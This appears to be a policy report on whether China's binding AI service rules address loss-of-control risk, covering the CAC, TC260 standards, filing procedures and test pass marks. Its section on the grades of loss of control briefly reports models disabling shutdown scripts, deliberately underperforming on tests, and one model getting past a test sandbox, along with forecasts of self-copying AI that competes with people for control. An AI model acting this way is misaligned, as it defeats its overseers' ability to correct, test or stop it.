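# Loss-of-Control Risk in China's Regulation of AI Services

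## What is the question, and what makes a Chinese AI rule binding?

China regulates artificial intelligence mainly through rules for services that the public can use. Before a company launches a chatbot, it must register the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and satisfy officials that the chatbot's answers are acceptable. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the main motive for these binding rules has been to control politically sensitive content.

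A separate set of official documents deals with the danger of AI escaping human control. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework ("the Framework"), a catalogue of AI risks and suggested countermeasures. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters would not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself and competes with people for control. The committee issued new editions in September 2025 and September 2026. President Xi Jinping raised the same concern in July 2026, when he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

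The CAC, China's leading regulator of the internet, data and AI, is behind both efforts. It also guides the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts many of the country's technical AI standards and publishes the Framework. So the people who worry about loss of control work closely with the people who could order companies to address it. The question here is how far they have done so, and the answer depends on what counts as loss of control and what counts as a binding rule.

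### What loss of control means

Loss of control (in Chinese *shikong*, 失控) means that people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a plan for responding to such incidents, follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, and reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control and meet a further condition about how hard control would be to regain. The broader definition is more useful for China, because Chinese officials and companies use the same word for events of very different size. It helps to separate these events into three grades.

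The mildest case is an agent that exceeds its permissions. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with tools, rather than only answering questions. Suppose a company lets an agent read its invoices, and careless access settings also let it pay them. If the agent pays one, it has done something nobody authorised, but staff can still revoke its access and switch it off, so their control is weakened but, strictly speaking, not yet lost. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the current edition, lists this among the ordinary security risks of agents and attributes it to badly managed identities and permissions.

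Resistance to correction or shutdown is more serious. A model told to stop works around the instruction, for instance by disabling its shutdown script, a behaviour that TC260 cites from industry reports. Tighter permissions may no longer help, since the model is defeating the means of enforcing them. Concealment belongs in this grade too, because a model that deliberately does worse on a test deprives its developers of information they would need to correct it.

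In the gravest case, people collectively lose control of AI in general, not just one operator of one system, and cannot get it back. This is the scenario in the 2024 Framework, and it remains a forecast that nobody has observed.

The borders between the grades are not sharp. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a sandbox (a sealed test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. The model certainly exceeded its permissions. Whether such a case also counts as resistance depends on what the model does when the testers try to bring it back under control. *All Governances Papers*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a comparable scale that runs from "Deviation" through "Bounded" to "Strict" loss of control and grades incidents by severity and persistence. The grades here are based on what has failed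 (an access limit, a means of correction, or human control as such), because that determines what a regulator could order and to whom. A regulator can tell a provider to limit an agent's permissions or to test whether a shutdown command works, but it is much harder to name who owes a duty to keep humanity in charge.

The distinction also helps readers avoid reading too much into the phrase "loss of control". In November 2026, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a self-discipline pact on agents. The pact lists "behavioural loss of control" with unauthorised operations and privacy leaks, according to Cui (崔, 2026), in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* ("Agents get a self-discipline pact for secure interconnection"). In that list, the phrase most naturally means an agent misbehaving inside a business, not machines competing with people for power.

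### The ranks of Chinese instruments

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, set most of the hierarchy of rules in three statutes. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) determines who may issue which rules and which rule prevails in a conflict. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) determines which kinds of rules may create penalties. The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) separates the standards companies must follow from those the state only encourages.

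| Instrument | Who issues it | Penalty for breach | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Any kind, including detention | Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 |
| State Council regulation | The State Council (China's cabinet) | Any kind except loss of personal freedom | Network Data Security Management Regulations |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or agencies | Penalties within the limits of higher law; otherwise warnings, public criticism and capped fines | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services |
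| Normative document | Usually ministries or agencies | None of its own | Joint guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | The State Council or a body it authorises | Ban on supply, plus penalties under other laws | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The national standardisation authority | None, though a company that announces it can incur civil liability | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services |
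| TC260 technical document | TC260 or its secretariat | None | The Framework |

The rows do not run strictly from hard to soft. A mandatory standard binds a company far more tightly than a normative document does.

Laws rank highest and take the longest to pass. A bill normally goes through three rounds of review, which take six to fourteen months according to NPC Observer, a site that follows the legislature. China has no general AI law, although a senior Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that the country was accelerating research into one. The closest equivalent is a clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law, the first in that law to deal with AI. Zhang (张) explains in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障* ("Building a structure of joint governance") that the clause supports AI research and calls for better ethical norms, stronger risk monitoring and new methods of safety supervision. These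 are tasks for the state, and the clause places no specific duties on developers.

State Council regulations, which the Premier signs, come next. The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, require providers of generative AI services to manage the security of their training data. This duty is binding, but it addresses data security rather than loss of control.

Most of the AI rules that companies deal with are departmental rules. An agency can make one much faster than the legislature can pass a law, because a ministerial meeting decides on it and the head of the department signs it. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Generative AI Measures), which the CAC and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023, have this rank. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, departments cannot add to anyone's obligations without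 a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. The CAC would therefore need such a basis for a rule against loss of control, and the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law might provide one, although it is general.

The same principle applies to penalties. Where higher law already punishes an act, a department may only fill in the details. Where higher law does not cover the act, the department may set its own penalties, limited to warnings, notices of criticism and fines up to a ceiling that the State Council sets.

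Article 16 of the penalty law, passed by the National People's Congress, bars normative documents ranking below departmental rules from establishing penalties. This limits the guidelines on agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026. The Straits Times reports that they "require" developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and that they name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Although the requirement is worded as a command, an official could fine a company for ignoring it only if another text made that conduct an offence.

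An instrument's title is a poor guide to its legal rank. Statutes usually have "Law" in the title, but NPC Observer points out that a few are called "regulations", "rules" or "measures", and ministries also use "measures" for lower-ranking instruments. The signature is more reliable. The President signs the order that promulgates a law, the Premier signs the order for a State Council regulation, and the head of the department signs the order for a departmental rule.

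Article 25 of China's Standardization Law makes mandatory standards binding by prohibiting anyone from making, selling, importing or providing a product or service that doesn't meet them. One such standard for AI, in force since September 2025, specifies how providers must label AI-generated content. Labelling duties helped drive the stricter enforcement that China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes.

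In July 2026 the standardisation authority approved a project for a mandatory standard on agents. The CAC manages the project, and China Mobile and two state technical institutes lead the drafting. According to Yi (宜, 2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* ("World's first mandatory national standard on agent safety formally approved as a project"), the reason is that the risk has spread from what a system outputs to what it does on its own, through runaway permissions, misused tools and departures from the user's intent. The standard is to cover agents offered to the public and provide a legal basis for supervision and market access. Approval only starts the drafting, so the standard doesn't bind anyone yet.

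TC260's technical documents have the least formal force. The committee's secretariat issues practice guides to publicise standards and offer practical guidance, according to the preface to a draft guide on AI applications, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026) ("Cybersecurity Standards Practice Guide"). World Internet Conference (2026) noted that TC260's ethics guidelines of May 2026 are described as a "principle-based and reference technical document". The Framework is in the same class. When the CAC announced the 2025 edition, it called it a technical document of the committee, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

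### A three-part test

Rank alone does not settle whether concern about loss of control has become law, as the clause in the Cybersecurity Law shows. The later sections therefore ask the same three things of every text:

1. Does it impose a duty on an identifiable party?
2. Can an authority enforce that duty?
3. Does the duty concern control of the system, rather than its content?

An identifiable party is a person or organization that an official could write to, such as a provider, a developer or a university laboratory. A sentence such as "risk monitoring should be strengthened" does not identify one. Enforcement includes fines, bans and the power to withhold an approval that a company needs.

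The line between control and content is the hardest to draw, because some duties serve both. A provider that must be able to suspend its chatbot when it produces illegal text has, in a sense, an off switch. A workable test is whether the duty would still apply if every word the system produced were lawful. Under this test, a duty to let users halt an agent partway through a task counts as control, but a duty to stop generating banned material does not, even where the engineering is similar.

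The examples so far fail different conditions. The Cybersecurity Law's AI clause has the highest rank available but applies to no company. The labelling standard gives providers an enforceable duty, but that duty is about content rather than control. TC260 addresses developers directly in parts of the Framework and is plainly concerned with control, but no authority can punish a developer who ignores the Framework. The planned agent standard could meet all three conditions if the final text matches its announced aims. Even then, most of the risks Yi lists belong to the mildest grade, an agent exceeding its permissions.

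### Why "binding" is a matter of degree

The enforcement question needs more than a yes-or-no answer, because a Chinese regulatory text can gain force without changing its rank. This happens most clearly through approval. GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, which a company may in principle ignore. But it sets out the security requirements for generative AI services, and the CAC's reviewers check for compliance with them when a provider files a model, so a company that wants to launch has little choice but to comply. If it doesn't, it does not get its filing. No official has imposed a penalty, so the ban on penalties in lower-ranking documents does not apply.

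Companies can also bind themselves to standards. Under Articles 27 and 36 of the Standardization Law, a company must announce the standards it applies, and its products must meet them. If they do not, the company bears civil liability.

Even the Framework can put some pressure on companies. In an interview carried by Huaqiao Net (华侨网), *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again"), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, accepted that the 2026 edition is not compulsory but called it a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. This is one scholar's expectation, and the pressure is weaker than that of a filing requirement, since a company cannot know in advance when an official will measure it against the Framework or what will follow if it falls short.

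Guidance can also become binding over time. Sheehan and Singer found that within four months of the first Framework's release, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and that standards on labelling were in force by the autumn of 2025. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does. According to Geopolitechs, however, the CAC did not hurry to make new hard law after its rules on generative AI, and instead kept up its influence through yearly updates of the Framework. The labelling standards also deal with content, so they show that TC260 can move fast but not whether it will do so for loss of control.

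Pressure through approval works only on developers that need approval. The Generative AI Measures cover services offered to the public in China, so a laboratory that trains a powerful model and uses it only in-house has nothing to file under them. A voluntary standard that gets its force from filing therefore puts no pressure on that laboratory.

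## Why is Chinese AI regulation organised around content services and the Cyberspace Administration?

The Generative AI Measures do not cover in-house laboratories, and this boundary is older than generative AI. The CAC developed its AI rules from earlier rules for news sites and social media, which dealt with what people might read online and what they might then do together. A system used only inside a company does not raise these concerns, however capable it is.

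### An agency for online content

In May 2011 the State Council's general office set up the CAC's predecessor, the State Internet Information Office, to clean up the internet and manage online news. The office belonged to the propaganda system from the start, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). The State Council re-established it in August 2014. A one-sentence authorisation, which appears in DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014), made it responsible for "Internet information content management work nationwide" and gave it enforcement powers. Xinhua's *New office to regulate Internet content in China* (2014) cited false reports and libel on social media as background.

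The agency, which now took its present English name, had a broad task but little influence at first. The Lowy Institute describes its struggles with better-resourced bodies such as the Central Propaganda Department and the Ministry of Public Security. The Cybersecurity Law, in force from June 2017, strengthened the agency by putting it in charge of coordinating cybersecurity work across ministries, and two laws passed in 2021 extended that role to data security and personal information. In 2018 the party leadership placed the agency directly under the Central Committee. Its director in 2022, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy head of the propaganda department.

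### Where the "public opinion" test came from

The CAC's test for which services need a security assessment also began with online news. From December 2017, online news providers had to assess any new technology that could shift public opinion or mobilise people, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *China Issues Rule on Security Assessment of New Technologies* (2017). In November 2018, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security applied a similar test to internet information services in general. Creemers (2018), in *Translation*, translated the test's two parts as "public opinion properties" (others write "attributes") and "social mobilization capacity".

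A service meets the test if it offers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams or similar features. A catch-all clause covers any other service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilise people to take part in particular activities.

The provider carries out the assessment itself or hires an outside firm, and must fix any weaknesses it finds. It then submits a report to the local internet regulator and the police, before launch if the service is new. Officials review the report on paper, can order the provider to repeat the assessment, and can inspect the business on site. If they see a major risk to national security or social order, provincial officials bring in experts. A provider must also carry out a new assessment if a sharp rise in users or a new technology greatly changes the service's influence on opinion, or if banned information has spread on the service.

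The checklist covers the staff who vet information, checks on users' real identities, logs of what users post, and arrangements for helping the police. It also requires providers to have technical measures against "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". The risk here is that a crowd that has organised itself through the service gets out of hand, which is different from the loss of control in the Framework.

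Nothing in this test measures what a system can do by itself. Even a small parenting forum falls inside it.

### Why recommendation algorithms came first

China began regulating AI with the algorithms that choose which posts or products a user sees, a strange starting point because they hardly feature in international debates about AI. Sheehan (2024), in the Carnegie Endowment study *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traced the choice to one app.

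Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok, picked each user's stories by algorithm. By 2016 it had become the most popular news app in China. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the company should not try to instil values in its users, and rejected the suggestion that it needed an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, replied the same month that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an era of algorithms. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

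Apps such as Toutiao had real abuses, including dishonest medical advertisements, but Sheehan thinks the main worry was about who decided what people saw. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and Toutiao let software choose stories based on each reader's interests. The algorithm rule of December 2021 therefore requires providers to let staff intervene manually in lists of trending topics. This requires human control over an automated system, but its purpose is to steer content.

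The drafters also addressed other concerns. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of two delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights to meet them. Public anger followed, and Article 20 of the rule requires companies that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the magazine piece prompted this provision. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition law, signed the final version and probably asked for its new ban on using algorithms to build monopolies.

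The rule on fabricated media has a similar history. In February 2019 an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a television drama, and the video went viral. That August a face-swapping app, Zao, reached the top of Apple's Chinese app store within days, and by November the CAC had hurriedly issued a rule on fake audio and video. Much of the early concern was about privacy and people's rights over their own likeness, rather than politics. In May 2020 the technology company Tencent, which had commercial plans for AI-generated media, proposed "deep synthesis" as a milder name than "deepfakes". The CAC adopted the term and the much wider definition that came with it. As a result, the deep synthesis rule it signed in November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, already covered machine-written text.

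### How the test passed into the AI rules

The algorithm rule brought the 2018 test into AI regulation. It requires a provider whose algorithm has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation to file the algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of starting the service, and to attach a security self-assessment report. Sheehan thinks the CAC probably modelled this report on the 2018 rule.

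The registry that receives the filings was new, and the idea for it came from more than one source. Liu Deliang, a legal academic, called for one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that without a register, nobody could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

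The next two rules refer back to the algorithm rule. Article 19 of the deep synthesis rule requires providers with the same attributes to follow the same filing procedure, and extends it to companies that supply their underlying technology, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) explained. Article 17 of the Generative AI Measures again uses the two attributes as the test, and requires both a security assessment and a filing under the algorithm rule. For generative AI, the drafters kept a threshold that the CAC had first used for news sites rather than writing one based on the power of the model.

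### From the April 2023 draft to the July 2023 text

After ChatGPT, the CAC decided that its new deep synthesis rule was inadequate. The rule arose from concerns about fake video, and the labels it required made less sense for text. It also covered only internet services. The CAC published a draft of the Generative AI Measures on 11 April 2023, and the final text followed on 10 July. The table compares the draft, as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Translation*, with the final version in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

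| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Ambiguous | Outside the Measures if the public gets no service |
| Security assessment and filing | All services offered to the public | Only services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
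| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Banned output | Provider must filter it and, within three months, stop the model from repeating it | Provider must stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month limit |
| Penalties where higher law is silent | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, with no fine |

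Most of these changes replace a requirement to achieve a result with a requirement to make an effort. Providers could hardly have met the original requirements, because developers train chatbots on text from millions of websites and no one has found a way to stop chatbots from making things up. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, attribute much of the softening to comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime and from research institutes attached to ministries. The CAC approved the final text internally on 23 May, thirteen days after the consultation closed.

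The revision made some duties stricter. Providers must now explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical support. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

The draft Measures left unclear whether they covered research and internal use. In Huang and colleagues' English translation, Article 2 of the draft applies to the research, development and use of generative AI products, and also to services for the public. But the Chinese sentence can equally mean that the Measures cover only people who develop or use such products in order to serve the public. The final text settles this with a separate paragraph exempting companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

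In a commentary on the final text, Han Kun (2023) linked the exemption to public comments on the draft and to the aim of encouraging innovation. The exemption lightened the burden on developers while they were building a model, and reassured the many businesses that wanted to use AI for their own office work. None of these reasons involves a judgment that an unreleased model is safe. The exemption also suited a content regulator, which had little to gain from checking text the public would never see.

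The softening mattered less for loss of control than it might appear from the table. Neither version has an article on systems that resist or evade the people running them. Even if the draft did cover research laboratories, its Article 6 required a security assessment only before a public launch, so a laboratory that never launched anything would not have needed an assessment.

### What the other ministries do

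The CAC makes these rules with other ministries and outside experts. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, it writes the draft, often with help from experts attached to other ministries, and then brings those ministries in as co-signatories. Signing commits them to the rule and makes enforcement easier. More than a hundred outside experts may work on a single regulation. Sheehan names Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, as one of the scholars who stand out in these debates.

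Each of the other bodies has its own field. The Ministry of Science and Technology is responsible for research and development and has led on research ethics. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with the industry. At the CAC's request, a committee led by a think tank under the ministry studied recommendation algorithms and deepfakes from 2019 and drafted technical requirements for them. The police receive the security assessments. Under Article 16 of the Generative AI Measures, the education, broadcasting and publishing authorities supervise the technology within their own remits, and any special rules for news, film or the arts take precedence over the Measures.

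The principle that people should stay in control of AI appeared early in China's research policy, separately from its binding rules on content. In 2019 an expert committee linked to the Ministry of Science and Technology included "controllable" among its eight principles for AI. Its ethical norms of September 2021 added that humans should keep control of AI systems and bear ultimate responsibility for them. Three months later the CAC and three other agencies, not including the science ministry, signed the algorithm rule, which set binding requirements for content and an enforceable filing duty.

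A content mandate also limits what the lead agency can readily do. One limit is technical expertise. When CAC officials first discussed algorithm filings with ByteDance, they "displayed little understanding of the technical details", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Sheehan cites, and the company's staff resorted to metaphors. Officials have had several years to learn since then, and the legal limit may be harder to overcome. In 2022 DigiChina judged that the CAC's power to make rules directly was unclear outside online content and cross-border data. A rule on how laboratories test unreleased models would fall within the science ministry's field and would probably need that ministry's signature.

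### Political priorities or available tools?

This design has two plausible explanations. One is that party leaders cared most about information, and the rules followed their priorities. The other is that the CAC happened to have a mandate, a test and an assessment procedure already, and applied them to each new technology.

The choice of first target supports the political explanation. According to Sheehan, the overriding goal of the early rules was to control information, and the text of the algorithm rule does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". Available tools do not by themselves explain why the CAC was chosen, because the industry ministry's predecessor was running website registries long before the CAC opened its first registry, for blockchain services, in 2019. The lack of a tool has not always stopped the CAC either. In July 2021 it opened a cybersecurity review of the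 ride-hailing company DiDi two days after the company's share sale in New York, although DigiChina points out that the existing rules did not appear to cover such a sale. Eight days after opening the review, the CAC proposed a rule that would cover such sales.

Some of these political priorities came from below the top leadership. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had directed the details of the rules, and the protection for delivery riders can be traced to sociologists and a magazine. The CAC also had a large role in setting priorities. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as matters for legislation over the next five years, and Sheehan credits the CAC with getting them on the list.

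The legal-tools explanation accounts for why the design lasted better than politics does, because it was quicker to reuse a procedure that officials and companies already knew than to invent one for a technology that few of them understood. By 2023 the government wanted a strong AI industry, and the final Generative AI Measures were softer than the draft on data, accuracy and fines, but they still included the old public opinion test and the filing procedure. The design apparently also outlasted a change of drafters, since Sheehan infers from the addresses for public comments that a different bureau of the CAC wrote the generative AI draft. That draft had dropped the public opinion test and required every service offered to the public to pass an assessment. When the CAC narrowed this duty, it returned to the 2018 wording.

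Politics seems to have determined which agency led and what it regulated first, and the agency's existing tools then shaped the rules that followed. These influences are hard to separate completely, since the leadership gave the CAC its content powers in 2014 to bring online speech under firmer control.

In 2023 Sheehan doubted whether the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved beyond content. So far it has, and newer proposals still follow its approach of regulating services offered to the public. A CAC draft of December 2025 on chatbots that imitate human personalities applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, and the planned mandatory standard on agents is also meant for agents offered to the public.

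## What must a public AI service do to be filed, and what does the review test?

A company that launches a chatbot in China in late 2026 has to comply with up to five sets of service rules. Each new set added duties and left the older sets in force, so one chatbot can need two different filings and more than one security assessment.

| Rules | In force from | What they cover | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
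| Algorithm recommendation provisions | March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to generate, recommend, rank, filter or schedule | File the algorithm with a self-assessment report, if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Online services that use AI to create or alter text, images, sound or video | The same filing under the same test, for technical suppliers as well as providers |
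| Generative AI Measures | August 2023 | Services that generate content for the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing, under the same test |
| Labelling measures and GB 45438-2025 | September 2025 | Providers under the three rules above, and platforms that carry AI-generated content | Labels that people can see, and hidden labels in the file data |
| Humanlike interaction measures | July 2026 | Services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction with an imitation person | Security assessment at launch and again as the service grows |

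### What each layer adds

The algorithm provisions cover five types of algorithm, including those that generate content, such as chatbots, and those that make scheduling decisions, such as the software that assigns orders to delivery riders. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, the CAC has 30 working days after a provider files to issue a number and publish the filing, or to refuse and give reasons. The provider must report any change to the filed details within ten working days, and must cancel the filing within twenty working days if it closes the service.

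The deep synthesis provisions use the same procedure, and the CAC's online filing system treats deep synthesis and content generation as a single category. Han Kun explains that, in practice, this ended an argument over whether the two rules meant different things.

The Generative AI Measures let a provider file shortly after launch, as the algorithm provisions do. In practice, however, the CAC runs a second filing for generative AI services, which companies complete before they open to the public. An app that only calls a model somebody else has already filed, for example through a programmable interface (API), goes through a lighter procedure called registration. The national CAC completes filings and its local offices handle registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) ("Announcement on generative AI services that have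 completed filing").

The labelling measures require a notice that people can see or hear in the text, picture, sound or video. They also require a label hidden in the file's metadata that identifies the provider, so that a platform can detect AI-generated material when someone posts it and warn readers.

### Humanlike services

The CAC and four other agencies issued the measures on humanlike interaction in April 2026. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking in order to keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Customer service bots, office assistants, teaching tools and similar services are exempt if they do not do this.

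A provider must assess the service and send a report to the provincial CAC office when it launches the service or adds humanlike functions to an existing one. It must do so again when new technology greatly changes the service, or when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These user thresholds, taken from the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, mainly apply to services that have grown since launch, because every launch already requires a report. A possible threat to national security or the public interest also triggers an assessment, and provincial officials can order one.

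The assessment covers training data, complaints, protection for children and older people, and how well the provider recognises and helps users in a crisis. The provider must also report the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. None of the listed items concerns what the system can do on its own.

Article 19 of the measures does impose a duty that concerns control. The provider must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, and may not continue the conversation to keep the user there. This duty passes the three-part test because it falls on an identifiable company, officials can punish a breach, and it would apply even if everything the chatbot said were lawful. But it is a very small example of control. It is meant to protect people from a chatbot that tries to keep them from leaving, and it ends one conversation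 without affecting the underlying model.

The drafters removed two other references to control from the final text. In the draft of December 2025, Article 3 included preventing "abuse and loss of control" (滥用失控) among the principles of supervision. The final Article 3 omits the phrase, which imposed no duty and, in a rule about companion apps, may only have meant products getting out of hand. The draft also required staff to take over a conversation manually in high-risk situations, such as when a user was considering suicide. The final text instead requires "necessary" intervention, including help for the user and a call to a guardian or emergency contact. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026), from the newsletter of the consultancy Concordia AI, attributes such changes to the difficulty industry would have had in meeting the requirements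 at scale.

The fines are small. Where higher law sets no penalty, officials can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the breach is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. If the breach harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) converts the maximum to about US$30,000. Officials can also order a company to stop the service, which matters far more than the fines. App stores must check that a humanlike app has completed its assessment and filing before they list it, so a provider that skips these steps may lose its customers even if no official acts against it.

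Two of the largest consumer apps announced cuts before the measures took effect on 15 July 2026. In early July, ByteDance's Doubao told users that its custom agents would go offline on 15 July. Alibaba's Qwen said it would disable "humanlike interactive agents" and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. According to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026), these "agents" were chatbots that users or the companies had set up with particular skills and speaking styles, including tutors, role-play characters and companions, and were not necessarily able to use tools to carry out tasks.

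Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as its reason and did not mention the law, so the evidence for a link to the measures is the timing and the wording of Qwen's notice. A company might prefer withdrawal because, when any user can write a new persona, it cannot know in advance which personas will become emotional companions, or which of those a child will talk to.

### One chatbot from preparation to launch

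Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot called Heron. Heron answers general questions and has no companion function, so the humanlike measures do not apply yet.

The company's preparation starts with the training data. It samples each source before collecting from it, and leaves the source out if more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes political, discriminatory, commercial and personal harms. After collection it samples the material again and applies the same limit. It then filters everything that remains. The people who label data for training must pass an assessment, and a second person must approve every label that concerns safety.

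Next the company builds its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, runs the tests and writes the assessment report. Until recently, TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, set the form of this report. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), translates it. Under TC260-003, a company marked each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attached evidence. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for the assessment's legal side all had to sign. The national standard that followed has no chapter on signatures.

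Heron's company applies to the CAC office for Zhejiang, where it is based. Besides the assessment report, provincial offices typically ask for the user agreement, the rules for labelling data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Officials also try the chatbot themselves, normally through test accounts the company supplies. The provincial office passes the file to the national CAC, which completes the filing and gives Heron a number. The technical standard sets no timetable for this filing, and the 30-day limit in the algorithm provisions applies to the other filing.

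After launch, the company must show the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page. It should update the keyword list at least weekly and the test questions at least monthly. After an important update to the model, it must repeat its own safety assessment, although the standard does not define "important". If the company later gives Heron a companion persona, it must also send Zhejiang a report under the humanlike measures. A travel agency that builds an app using Heron's API can register the app locally instead of filing a model of its own.

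### How a voluntary standard became a condition

The Generative AI Measures require a security assessment but contain no pass marks, which TC260-003 later supplied. Its general provisions required providers to carry out the assessment in Chapter 9 when they filed, and to submit the report. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, described the document as a clear standard for the assessment under Article 17 of the Measures.

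The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 replaced it as the benchmark in November 2025. The introduction, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), states that the standard supports "filing and registration management, testing, and evaluation" and is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Its role in filing makes this voluntary standard a condition of launch in practice.

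Officials still have some discretion. Under TC260-003, a company that missed a requirement could show that a different measure was just as safe, or submit a plan for meeting the requirement later. The report would then conclude that the company partly met the requirements. TC260-003 did not specify whether a partial result was enough for a filing.

Companies that take the test also helped to write it. The drafting organisations for GB/T 45654-2025 include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Industry involvement probably makes the requirements more practical, and it also gave the companies a say in how hard they would be.

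### The 31 risks and the pass marks

Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. An answer counts as acceptable only if it contains none of them.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
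| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Breaching privacy, defamation, endangering health | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or infrastructure | 20 |

The whole bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, and the minimums for individual risks add up to 1,130, so the company chooses the subject of the rest. It also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the chatbot should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. Without this last bank, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything political.

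The company then draws samples from the banks and from its training data. These are the figures in the final standard:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each kind (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each kind | At least 98% acceptable |
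| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

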